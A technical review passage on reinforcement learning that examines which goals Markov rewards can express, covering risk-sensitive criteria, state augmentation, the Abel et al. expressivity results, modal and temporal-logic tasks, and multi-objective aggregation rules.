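A variance penalty also counts outcomes above the mean against an option. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 10 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. If the penalty is 0.3 times the variance, the ticket scores −1.7, so the designer would rather have nothing, which scores 0. The survey's version of the criterion avoids this by making the utility flat beyond a certain point. That version equals the mean minus half the variance only if no outcome is more than 1 above the mean.

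### What augmentation recovers

In the variance example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random payment of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. They blame the axiom about time for the failure in this example and conclude that augmenting the state overcomes the failure. We can test their diagnosis by scoring each policy as its expected total minus 3 times the variance of the total. Always choosing the opposite of the first payment guarantees a total of 1, so it scores 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

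An augmented reward can make the better plan optimal. The key is that the variance of $G$ is the smallest possible value of $\mathbb{E}[(G-\eta)^2]$, which occurs when $\eta$ is the mean. So for a penalty of $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G) = \max_\eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[G - \lambda (G - \eta)^2\right]$$

With $\eta$ fixed, the right side is an expected utility of the total. The best plan has a mean total of 1, so we set $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 3$. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 then have utilities of −3, 1 and −1. After a first payment of 0, choosing 1 earns a new reward of 4. After a first payment of 1, choosing 1 earns −2 and choosing 0 earns nothing. The agent therefore chooses the opposite of the first payment in both cases.

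But this reward doesn't reproduce the whole ranking of policies. One agent always chooses 1 after a 0, and after a 1 chooses 1 again with probability two-thirds. Its total is 1 with probability two-thirds and 2 otherwise, which scores 0.67. That is lower than the score for never choosing 1 after a 1 (1) or always doing so (0.75). Under any reward, however much of the past it depends on, the expected return changes linearly as the probability of choosing 1 again rises from 0 to 1, so the randomizing agent can't have a lower expected return than both of the others.

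So Bowling and colleagues' remedy works if the designer only wants an optimal policy, but it doesn't meet their own definition of expressing a goal, which requires the reward to rank all policies as the designer does. Their diagnosis is also incomplete, because the variance penalty breaks the independence axiom as well as the axiom about time. Elsewhere in the paper, they connect independence with risk aversion themselves.

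The designer also has to know the right $\eta$ before she can write the reward. If she doesn't, she can solve the augmented task for many values of $\eta$ and keep the one with the highest optimum. This still takes much less computation than searching through every policy that remembers the past, but it means solving many reward problems instead of one.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes. At a level of 5%, for example, it is the average total in the worst 5% of runs. It ignores the size of any good luck outside that group, so it avoids the main fault of a variance penalty. In the survey it measures losses, and with the sign changed to suit rewards, its formula is

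$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - G,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of runs that count as the worst, and $\eta$ is a threshold. The expectation is the average shortfall below the threshold, where a total above it has a shortfall of zero. (The survey also prints a piecewise utility for CVaR with its two cases swapped, but its formula with the threshold is correct.)

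For any fixed threshold $\eta$, this is again an expected utility, where the utility rises with slope $1/\alpha$ up to $\eta$ and is flat above it. The designer can add the running total to the state, reward the agent for changes in this utility, and search over thresholds as she did for the variance.

Suppose an agent with this criterion faces the gamble with two coins and maximizes the average of the worst half of its runs. Viewed from the start, the worst half consists of the runs in which the first coin pays 0, since every other run ends with at least 10. Those runs average 4 if the agent takes the 4 and 5 if it flips, so its best plan is to flip after a 0.

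If the first coin pays 0 and the agent recalculates, it changes its mind and takes the 4, because the worst half of its remaining prospects is now worth 4 if it takes the 4 and 0 if it flips. The plan is inconsistent over time because the recalculation applies to a different set of runs. The worst half of the runs that remain after a 0 is only the worst quarter of the runs that the agent considered at the start.

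This also violates independence. Before the first coin lands, the choice between the 4 and the flip is one half of a mixture whose other half is a total of 10 or more. The possibility of a good first payment reverses the agent's preference about what to do after a bad one.

An agent can stay consistent by keeping its original threshold. With a threshold of 10, the utilities of totals 0, 4 and 10 are −10, −2 and 10. After a first payment of 0, flipping has an average utility of 0 and taking the 4 has a utility of −2, so the agent carries out its plan. But the agent is indifferent between totals of 10 or more, so if the first coin pays 10, it doesn't prefer a free 4 to nothing. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) makes the same point about agents that have accumulated enough stock. A designer who wants the agent to keep earning can add the ordinary mean to the criterion.

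Another way to achieve consistency is to apply the risk measure at every step, working backwards from the end. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) shows that this gives a Bellman equation and an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. However, this method optimizes a different objective from the CVaR of the total. Suppose ten fair coins each pay 0 or 10. The total averages about 37.7 over the worst half of outcomes. If the agent instead considers only the worst half of outcomes for each coin, it values each coin at 0 and therefore all ten at 0, even though the probability of earning nothing is less than one in a thousand.

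### Expectiles

An expectile is a kind of average that gives more weight to outcomes on one side of it. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (Patel, Gupte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to total cost, where lower is better. At a level of 0.75, each unit of cost above the expectile counts three times as much as each unit below it. A coin flip between costs of 0 and 4 then has an expectile of 3, because 4 is 1 unit above it, which counts three times, and 0 is 3 units below it.

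Expectiles violate independence too. The coin flip is as good as a sure cost of 3. But if each is mixed equally with a sure cost of 8, the mixture with the coin flip has an expectile of 6.5 and the other has one of 6.75, so the agent now prefers the first.

In Patel and colleagues' main example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a cost with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a steadier cost with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With two steps left and a discount of 0.9, choosing the steadier cost both times becomes better at a level between 0.76 and 0.77. They consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, so their agent can't take more or less risk in response to the costs it has already incurred.

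The best achievable expectile can also serve as a threshold. Once it is fixed, a policy with that expectile minimizes an expected cost in which overruns count more than savings, and the running total makes this an ordinary reward problem. These risk criteria can therefore be sorted as follows:

| Criterion for the total | Axiom it breaks | What adding the running total achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Expected exponential utility, no discount | None, given suitable multipliers | Nothing more is needed |
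| Expected square root | The one about time | The full ranking |
| Mean minus a multiple of variance | Independence | An optimal policy, given the right threshold |
| CVaR | Independence | An optimal policy, given the right threshold |
| Expectile | Independence | An optimal policy, given the right threshold |

### Learning with a running total

Several algorithms from 2025 and 2026 use this construction. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* combines stock with distributional reinforcement learning. The method requires that if each part of one mixture is at least as good as the matching part of another, the first mixture is at least as good overall. Every expected utility satisfies this requirement, which is close to the independence axiom. A variance penalty doesn't, so the method can't optimize it without a search over thresholds.

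The paper tests a deep learning agent called DηN on small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, the researchers could get a single trained agent to reach various specific scores by changing its starting stock. For example, they could aim for a score of 5 by starting the stock at −5 and penalizing any final sum other than zero. This shows that the agent uses its running total, though aiming for a score isn't the same as avoiding risk.

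Moghimi and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of discounting. Their agent observes the time as well as its stock, and the threshold sets the starting stock. The algorithm finds the best policy for every starting stock at once, then searches a grid of starting stocks for the best one.

They illustrate the combination with an agent that commits to one of six targets on a grid. Each target pays one of two equally likely amounts or, in one case, a guaranteed 20. Under their hyperbolic discount, the weight of a reward at step $t$ is $1/(1+t)$, which falls quickly at first and slowly later. With exponential utilities of increasing risk aversion, the best choices are:

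| Risk aversion | Fixed discount of 0.8 | Hyperbolic discount |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 or 0, after 4 moves | 40 or 0, after 2 moves |
| 0.5 | 40 or 10, after 6 moves | 70 or 20, after 10 moves |
| 1.5 | 20 for certain, after 8 moves | 40 or 30, after 12 moves |

Switching to the hyperbolic discount makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and makes both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one. An engineer who changes the discount to improve learning may therefore also change how the agent responds to risk.

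With a smooth utility, discounting eventually makes risk aversion unimportant, because later rewards can change the total only slightly. For the exponential utility, Moghimi and colleagues bound the loss from switching to a risk-neutral policy after a given step. If rewards vary by at most 10, the risk aversion is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the loss from switching after 30 steps is at most about 0.22.

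The largest experiment used 50 Atari games. The new method beat an earlier approach to hyperbolic discounting in 39 of them, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14% over three runs per game. This comparison tests consistency over time, since the earlier approach restarts its discounting at every step. It doesn't show that risk aversion works at this scale. The evidence on risk aversion comes from a simulated investment task, where risk-averse agents chose more conservative portfolios and typically paid for only one of two financial goals.

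### Learning with an exponential utility

The exponential doesn't need a running total, which makes it attractive for robots with many sensors. After fixing the numerical problems that appeared in CartPole, Granados and Pacheco tested their algorithm on three simulated robots: a swimmer, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker. Each robot could move left or right, and the researchers added random noise to the reward in one region. The noise had a standard deviation of 10 for the swimmer and the runner and 7 for the walker, but it averaged zero, so a risk-neutral agent had no reason to avoid that region.

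Over ten runs per task, the agent learned to spend little time in the noisy region. It outperformed an earlier exponential method on all three robots. It performed about as well overall as a method that penalizes the variability of each step's reward, but did better on the four-legged walker.

These tests show that the agent avoids noise, but they don't distinguish caution about the total reward from caution about the reward at each step. The noise makes both the individual rewards and their total unpredictable, so either kind of caution would keep the robot away. A better test would include a pair of gambles that differ only in the total.

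When its discount is below 1, the learning rule also optimizes something other than the stated objective, which is the exponential utility of the undiscounted total. The rule discounts the next state's risk-adjusted value at every step, which is closer to applying a risk measure recursively, as Bäuerle and Glauner do. This avoids the inconsistency over time caused by a discounted exponential utility.

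### Risk within a run

Some recent methods handle variability without measuring the risk of the total reward. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with another summary, such as the smallest reward, the average or the variance. The algorithm computes each summary backwards, one reward at a time. For the average, it keeps a running count and sum of the rewards, then divides the sum by the count.

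The variance here is of the rewards within one run. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent earns 1 on every step or 10 on every step. The rewards don't vary within either run, but the total is highly uncertain. If an agent instead always earns 0 and then 10, its rewards vary within the run, but its total is certain.

In a simulated moon landing, Tang and colleagues found that an agent with a variance penalty stayed in the air until the run ended. It avoided both landing and crashing because each brings an unusually large positive or negative reward. The variance penalty discourages a safe landing just as it discourages taking the free lottery ticket.

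They also trained an agent to manage investments using the Sharpe ratio, which divides average profit by the standard deviation of profit. The agent achieved a ratio of 1.12 in the test period, compared with 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. But these ratios had standard deviations of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22 across the five runs. If the runs were independent, the gap between the best two methods is about 1.2 standard errors, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

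Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, measure risk per step because they study agents that never stop learning. They argue that measuring the risk of the final total would require unlimited memory as the run grows, and that a recursive measure would prevent the agent from revising its view of a risk. They instead average the risk of each step's reward over a long run, which the agent can estimate from a limited stretch of recent experience.

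The researchers' agent repeatedly chooses between two states with different reward distributions. When they made it more risk-averse, it switched from the state with the higher average reward to the one with the better CVaR, in a test across 50 runs. In another test, across ten runs, it adapted when the distributions changed.

An agent that is risk-averse about total reward needs to remember only the running total, not its whole past, which weakens the memory objection. The running total can still grow without limit in an undiscounted task, and a policy that depends on it may be hard to learn. The designer of a machine that must perform steadily for years may care about the risk of a bad step anyway. But if she cares about the final total, Rojas and Lee's criterion doesn't help her. It assigns the same value to a coin flip that pays $10 on both steps or neither as to one that only decides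 which step pays $10, even though the second guarantees a total of $10.

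## Tasks defined by acceptable behavior

A designer may start out knowing only which policies she would accept, without a preference over histories or totals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is a learning agent that maximizes expected discounted reward. The question is whether Alice can always convey the task to Bob using only a Markov reward, in an environment with finitely many states and actions.

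The answer depends on how a task is defined, and Abel and colleagues consider three definitions. In all three, a policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, and its value is its expected return from the starting state.

Alice's task may be a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the set if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy has a strictly lower value. Without the second condition, a reward of 0 everywhere would express any set. In a looser version, the acceptable policies can have different values as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

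Her task may instead be an order on policies. She can rank some as great, some as good and some as bad, and the reward must be consistent with every comparison. The task may also be an order on histories of a fixed length, which suits instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal within twenty."

Abel and colleagues prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their proof needs only two states and two actions.

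### A state the agent never visits

One of their counterexamples has a single acceptable policy and can be set in the corridor. Alice wants the robot to stay in A, and to go right if it is ever in B. She rejects the policy that stays in A but would go left from B. A robot that stays in A never reaches B, so the two policies produce the same history and have the same return under any reward.

As before, a reward of −1 for every departure from the chosen policy makes that policy optimal. But the rejected policy departs from it in only one state, which it never reaches, so it receives no penalty and is also optimal.

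Alice's distinction makes sense if something might push the robot into B, but then her model of the environment should include that possibility. If the model includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of sliding from A to B, the penalty for departures gives the rejected policy a lower value, which solves the problem.

Bowling and colleagues also attribute the problem to the task. Alice breaks their rule for comparing policies because she prefers one of two policies that produce identical lotteries over histories. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that one of Pitis's axioms rules out such preferences, and they call their other counterexample more interesting.

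### One action in each room

In that counterexample, Alice wants Bob to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Suppose Bob is a robot that alternates between a kitchen and a hall and either vacuums or mops on each visit. Alice wants one room vacuumed and the other mopped, but she doesn't mind which room gets which. She accepts the two policies that do this and rejects the two that clean both rooms the same way.

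Suppose some Markov reward makes both acceptable policies optimal. The robot visits both rooms under either policy, and an optimal policy takes an optimal action in every state it visits. One policy vacuums the kitchen and mops the hall, and the other does the reverse, so both actions are optimal in both rooms. Any policy that always takes an optimal action is optimal, so vacuuming both rooms is optimal, and so is mopping both.

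The looser version fails as well. Let $K_v$ and $K_m$ be the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the kitchen, and $H_v$ and $H_m$ those for the hall. If the robot starts in the kitchen, the returns over one round satisfy

$$(K_v + \gamma H_m) + (K_m + \gamma H_v) = (K_v + \gamma H_v) + (K_m + \gamma H_m)$$

The acceptable policies are on the left and the rejected ones on the right. The two sums are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both beat both rejected ones. The same equation rules out any reward that ranks the two-step histories as Alice does. Abel and colleagues add that the task stays inexpressible even if Alice can choose the discount or change how the actions move Bob between the states.

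The looser version does help with some other tasks. Suppose Alice would accept anything except mopping both rooms, because the water tank is too small. By the same argument, no reward makes the three acceptable policies equally good and the fourth worse. But a reward of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for mopping ranks mopping both rooms last. It also ranks vacuuming both rooms first, a preference Alice doesn't have.

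### Moving in one direction

Abel and colleagues also describe a robot on a grid that has to keep moving in the same direction. Its state is its position. Alice accepts four policies: always left, always right, always up and always down. If a run can start in any cell, the proof for the two rooms applies here too. Any reward that makes all four policies optimal also makes all four moves optimal in every cell, so a robot that zigzags is optimal too.

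If every run starts in the same cell and every move succeeds, the grid is a weaker example. Alice can subtract 1 whenever the robot turns in another cell in the starting row or column, because its position there shows which way it set out. Every zigzag then scores less than a straight line. The reward still fails by the strict definition, but only because it can't separate policies whose only differences are in cells the robot never visits.

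A DeepMind blog post of the same title, by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), describes a task without this weakness. A robot has to go all the way around an obstacle, clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through every cell of the ring around the obstacle, so a reward that makes both routes optimal makes both directions optimal in every cell. Moving back and forth between two neighboring cells is then optimal too.

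### Adding the last action to the state

Bowling and colleagues trace the two-room failure to their axiom about time. Under that axiom, putting the same step before two futures can weaken a preference between them but can't reverse it. Alice prefers that the robot mop the hall if it has vacuumed the kitchen, and that it vacuum the hall if it has mopped the kitchen. Together, these preferences contradict the axiom. The printed argument considers only one of the two pasts, which isn't enough for a contradiction.

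The remedy is the same as for the second holiday. According to Bowling and colleagues, *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) resolves the counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing a new state. For the cleaning robot, adding its last action to the state is enough. Alice can then give −1 for repeating the last action and 0 for anything else. The robot can take either action first without penalty, and from then on it does best by alternating. Since the rooms alternate too, each room always gets the same treatment. Both acceptable policies have a return of 0, while a robot that treats both rooms alike gets −1 at every step after the first.

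Enlarging the state also creates new situations that some policies never reach. For example, a robot that always vacuums the kitchen never enters the hall just after mopping. Alice therefore has to treat policies that behave identically as the same policy, or the problem of unvisited states returns.

Many practical tasks can't be expressed with a Markov reward only because the state records too little. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet been served. This reward isn't Markov if the state shows only current requests and deliveries, but it becomes Markov if the state also records whether an order is outstanding. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds such records automatically, by converting a description of a history-dependent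 reward into an equivalent MDP.

Abel and colleagues knew that rewards could express more tasks if they depended on history or on a richer state. They fixed the states in advance to find out which tasks Markov rewards can express in a given environment.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

For a particular task and environment, Alice can check whether a suitable reward exists. The method relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards. The weight $w_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted, and the policy's value is

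$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} w_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

Alice knows the environment, so she can calculate the weights before choosing any rewards. Each of her demands then becomes a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards. Acceptable policies must have equal values, and every unacceptable policy must have a value lower by at least some margin $\varepsilon$. A linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints, finds the rewards with the largest margin. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, so the program needs a cap on the rewards. If the largest margin is positive, the rewards it finds express the task, and if it is 0, no Markov reward does.

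In the cleaning example, let $c$ be the shared value of the two acceptable policies over one round. Each rejected policy must be worth at most $c - \varepsilon$, so together they are worth at most $2c - 2\varepsilon$. But by the earlier equation, their values sum to exactly $2c$. The margin $\varepsilon$ therefore can't be positive, and the program correctly reports that no such reward exists.

The number of unacceptable policies could be a problem, since 20 states and three actions allow about 3.5 billion policies. Abel and colleagues show that the program needs to consider only the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. This works because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time, without its value ever falling. An unacceptable policy improved this way must pass through the fringe before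 it becomes acceptable. It is therefore worth no more than the fringe policy it passes through, which is worth less than any acceptable policy.

With 20 states and three actions, each acceptable policy has at most 40 neighbors on the fringe. (The paper's bound omits the number of states, but the fringe is small either way.) For an order on policies, the program is fast relative to the length of Alice's list of comparisons, but that list becomes impractically long if she ranks all 3.5 billion policies.

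Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using these algorithms to detect when the state omits something the task needs, which may be the algorithms' most practical use. When the program finds no reward for the cleaning task, Alice learns that she should change the state instead of trying more rewards.

### Rewards of only 0 and 1

The linear program must allow rewards to be any real number. If Alice can use only 0 and 1, deciding whether some reward fits her order on policies is NP-hard, so an algorithm that always decided this quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

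Abel and colleagues prove this by turning a logic puzzle into a reward problem. The puzzle is to make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list, such as "x or y or z", holds. Each variable x gets two final states, one for x and one for not-x, and a reward of 1 means "true". Bob chooses once, and each action leads at random to one of several final states.

Alice first ranks one certain outcome above another, which forces their rewards to be 1 and 0. She then asks that an even chance of x or not-x rank strictly between them, so exactly one of the pair must have a reward of 1. Finally, she asks that an equal chance of the three states in each clause rank above the outcome worth 0, so at least one of the three must be true. Any reward that fits her order is a solution to the puzzle. (The paper prints a different constraint for clauses made of negated variables, which requires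 the wrong thing. Using the same constraint for every clause repairs the proof.)

With real-valued rewards, Alice could satisfy all these comparisons without solving anything, by giving both states of every variable a reward of 0.5. The difficulty therefore comes from having to give each state one of only two values.

### The experiments

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, and ran the linear program on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed.

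In nearly every condition, some sets were inexpressible. Sets were harder to express when they were larger and, most clearly, when the acceptable policies in them were more different from each other. Many sets that were inexpressible under the stricter version of the task were expressible under the looser one.

Suppose Alice accepts only two of the 81 possible policies, and both visit every state. If they differ in two or more states, any reward that makes both optimal also makes their mixtures optimal, as in the cleaning example. A reward can therefore express her choice only if the two policies differ in exactly one state. Each policy differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so only 10% of random pairs are expressible. With six states, the figure falls to 1.6%.

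Abel and colleagues take their results as evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't just contrived corner cases. That is true of random sets of policies, but people don't choose which policies are acceptable at random. The policies a person would accept for a task usually have something in common, such as reaching the same goal, and the experiment doesn't measure how often sets like these are expressible.

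A separate experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the program has designed. The environment was a standard grid of 4 × 3 cells with a wall, a goal and a fire. Each move had a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire aimed at right angles to the direction it wanted to travel and waited for a slip to carry it that way. The agent trained for 250 episodes of 10 steps using Q-learning, a basic algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Abel and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

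With the designed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its final behavior was slightly less similar to the acceptable policies. This confirms that the designed reward works, but it isn't evidence that such rewards are better in general. Alice had to know the cautious policies before she could design the reward, and the experiment measured how closely the agent's behavior matched them.

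### One reward for several environments

So far Alice has known Bob's environment exactly. If Bob might be in any of several known environments, she can put the constraints from all of them into one linear program, which finds a single reward that works in all of them if one exists. Abel and colleagues prove that sometimes no such reward exists, even though each environment has a suitable reward.

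In one example, Bob starts in one of two states with equal probability. Alice wants him to take the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2. In one environment, the first action keeps Bob in his current state and the second moves him to the other state. If he follows Alice's policy, he ends up in state 1 and stays there, so she should reward state 1. In a second environment, the effects of the actions are swapped. Bob then ends up in state 2 under the same policy, so she should reward state 2 instead.

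This example works only because the reward depends on the state alone. If it can also depend on the action, a penalty of 1 for every departure from the policy succeeds in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for richer rewards but don't give one.

For orders on policies, at least, they are right. Suppose a robot chooses between a left door and a right door, then vacuums or mops the room behind it. In one building the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the hall, and in another building it is the other way around. Alice ranks left above right for a robot that vacuums whichever room it enters, and right above left for a robot that always mops. In the first building, adding the two comparisons cancels whatever the doors themselves are worth and leaves

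$$K_v + H_m > H_v + K_m$$

In the second building, the same steps give the opposite inequality. Each building has a suitable reward, but no single reward works in both, even one that depends on the state, the action and the next state.

Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will be in. This is partly because they define tasks by policies, and "left" means something different in each building. If Alice instead has preferences over histories that name the rooms, and those preferences satisfy Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, one reward and discount will express them in every environment.

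### Being able to return to the start

Some tasks depend on the environment even when Alice describes the rooms correctly. Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". The agent can follow this instruction without ever returning, as long as returning always remains possible.

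Suppose the corridor has a door between B and C. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the robot. Alice values reaching C at 1, but she subtracts 2 if the robot can't get back to A. She wants the robot to go to C in the first building and to stay in A in the second. But going straight to C and staying there produces the same history in both buildings, and so does staying in A. A fixed reward gives identical histories the same return, so it can't reverse the ranking between buildings. Even a reward that depends on the whole history fails unless the robot's observations show which kind of door it is.

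Skalse and Abate represent such tasks with a modal reward, which takes the environment's transition probabilities as an extra input. They prove that every modal reward has an equivalent ordinary reward in each particular environment, but that no single ordinary reward is equivalent to it in all environments unless the modal reward is "vacuous". Both results follow almost immediately from the definitions, because the extra input is constant once the environment is fixed, and "vacuous" means that a single ordinary reward works in every environment. The theorem therefore matters only because natural tasks, like the one with the door, aren't vacuous.

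They argue that having a different reward for each environment isn't good enough, because Alice would have to list every state from which the robot can return to A. With a complete map, a computer can make this list quickly by working backwards from A. Their objection is much stronger when the environment is unknown, as it often is in reinforcement learning, because the robot may have to go through a door to learn that it locks.

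Modal instructions are useful because models of the environment are often wrong. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that trains in a simulation and then works in the real world. If the simulation underestimates some danger, an agent that avoids only unsafe states may come very close to one. An agent that also avoids states from which it could quickly become unsafe has some room for error. Researchers have developed algorithms for particular tasks of this kind, including preventing side effects.

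### Visiting a place infinitely often

Engineers can also state goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A formula is true or false of an infinite history, and the agent maximizes the probability that the formula is true. Skalse and Abate note that these goals aren't modal in their sense, because a formula concerns only what actually happens.

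Some of these goals need only a little memory. For "visit A and later visit C", the state has to record whether the robot has been to A. But no Markov reward with a fixed discount below 1 can express "visit A infinitely often" (written "always eventually A" in the logic), even if the state records the past.

To see this, suppose a robot in A can stay there or leave forever, and consider policies that leave with some fixed probability at each step. A robot that never leaves satisfies the formula. A robot with any chance of leaving, however small, will eventually leave, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0. With a reward of 1 for each step in A and a discount of 0.9, the values are:

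| Chance of leaving at each step | Expected return | Probability of visiting A infinitely often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9.91 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0 |

A different reward wouldn't solve the problem. To match the formula, it would have to give every robot that might leave the same expected return, and give the robot that never leaves a higher one. But discounting gives the distant future almost no weight, so as the chance of leaving approaches 0, the expected return approaches that of never leaving, instead of jumping at 0 as the formula's value does.

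The reward in the table at least makes the right policy optimal, but in some other environments it doesn't. Suppose the robot can either visit A on each of the first three steps and then never again, or visit A on every tenth step forever. At a discount of 0.9, the three early visits are worth 2.71 and the endless ones only 0.59. At 0.99, the values are 2.97 and 9.55, so the robot chooses correctly. But for any fixed discount, the robot will choose wrongly if the gap between visits is long enough. Alice could penalize the first step of the three-visit route, but she would have to know the environment to do so.

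Judging the robot by its average reward per step avoids discounting but introduces a different error. Suppose one plan has an even chance of keeping the robot in A forever or shutting it down permanently, while another guarantees a visit to A every tenth step. The average reward is 0.5 for the first plan and 0.1 for the second, so the robot chooses the first, even though the second is certain to satisfy the formula and the first has only a 50% chance.

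Temporal logic can't express every task that reward can. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) proves that temporal logic, average reward and reward machines, which are rewards with a finite memory, can each express a task that the other two can't. A temporal logic formula is only true or false, so a robot satisfies "visit A infinitely often" equally well whether it visits A every minute or once a century.

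## Several objectives, hard constraints and unequal discount rates

A robot may have to visit A often, save its battery and avoid scratching the walls, and doing better at one can mean doing worse at another. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use. The designer can write a separate reward for each objective, so every policy has several expected returns, $J_1, J_2, \ldots, J_k$. She then needs a rule for ranking policies by these numbers. If the reward hypothesis is right, a single reward can replace the separate rewards and the rule.

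### The weighted-sum theorem

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can do this only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum. Suppose some Markov reward, with the same states and discount, ranks all policies as the rule does. Then there are weights $w_1, \ldots, w_k$ for which the reward

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,R_i(s,a)$$

also ranks them that way. A taxi designer who uses such a reward has decided how much energy a minute is worth, and that exchange rate stays the same however late the taxi is.

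The proof, like Abel and colleagues' linear program, uses the linearity of expected returns in a policy's discounted visit counts. If two policies have the same $J_1, \ldots, J_k$, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them equal expected returns. Slightly changing a policy that randomizes can shift its visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Any such shift that leaves $J_1, \ldots, J_k$ unchanged must therefore leave the single reward's $J$ unchanged. By linear algebra, $J$ is then a weighted sum of $J_1, \ldots, J_k$, up to a constant.

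The proof assumes that policies with equal expected returns tie. The paper's definition of a rule doesn't require this, but the theorem would be false without it, because a rule could then rank policies by a reward unrelated to the $J$s.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi showed that if each member and the group as a whole maximize expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. An MDP can have infinitely many histories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries over them, so Skalse and Abate's result needed its own proof.

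### Four rules that aren't weighted sums

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules that a designer might well want:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | By $J_1$, using $J_2$ only to break ties, and so on | Every reward that matters ranks policies the same way as the first one, or exactly the opposite way |
| Worst objective | By the smallest of the $J$s | One objective always has the smallest $J$ |
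| Threshold counting | By how many $J$s reach their thresholds | No threshold separates one policy from another |
| Constraint | By $J_1$ up to a threshold, then by $J_2$ | $R_1$ and $R_2$ rank policies the same way, or all policies are on the same side of the threshold |

The exceptions are degenerate because either one reward alone determines the ranking of policies or no choice is needed. The paper misses one exception for the worst-objective rule. If all the rewards rank policies the same way, ranking by the smallest $J$ gives the same order, even if the objective with the smallest $J$ differs between policies.

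A task with a single choice shows why the rules fail. Suppose the agent takes one option with probability $p$ and another otherwise. Each $J$ is then linear in $p$, and so is any weighted sum of them.

Suppose one option has returns of (4, 0) and another has (0, 4). Under the worst-objective rule, each option scores 0, but an even mixture has expected returns of (2, 2) and scores 2. No single reward can reproduce this ranking, because its expected return for the mixture is the average of its expected returns for the two options and can't exceed both. The constraint rule has the same problem if $J_1$ rises from 0 to 10 while $J_2$ falls from 10 to 0. With a threshold of 5 for $J_1$, policies get better until $J_1$ reaches 5 and worse after that.

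Threshold counting creates a jump. If the only threshold is $J_1 \ge 5$, policies with returns of 5 and 10 tie, so the line must be flat between them. It is then flat everywhere and can't rank a return of 4 below a return of 5. (The printed definition has its inequality reversed, which would make reaching more thresholds worse.)

A weighted sum of returns cannot express strict priority between objectives, because the first objective must decide the ranking even when policies differ on it only slightly. Suppose safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, and write each policy's returns as (safety, speed). A policy with returns of (1, 1) must rank above one with (1, 0), so speed needs a positive weight. But (1.001, 0) must rank above (1, 1), and so must (1.000001, 0), and no finite weight on safety is large enough for every such case.

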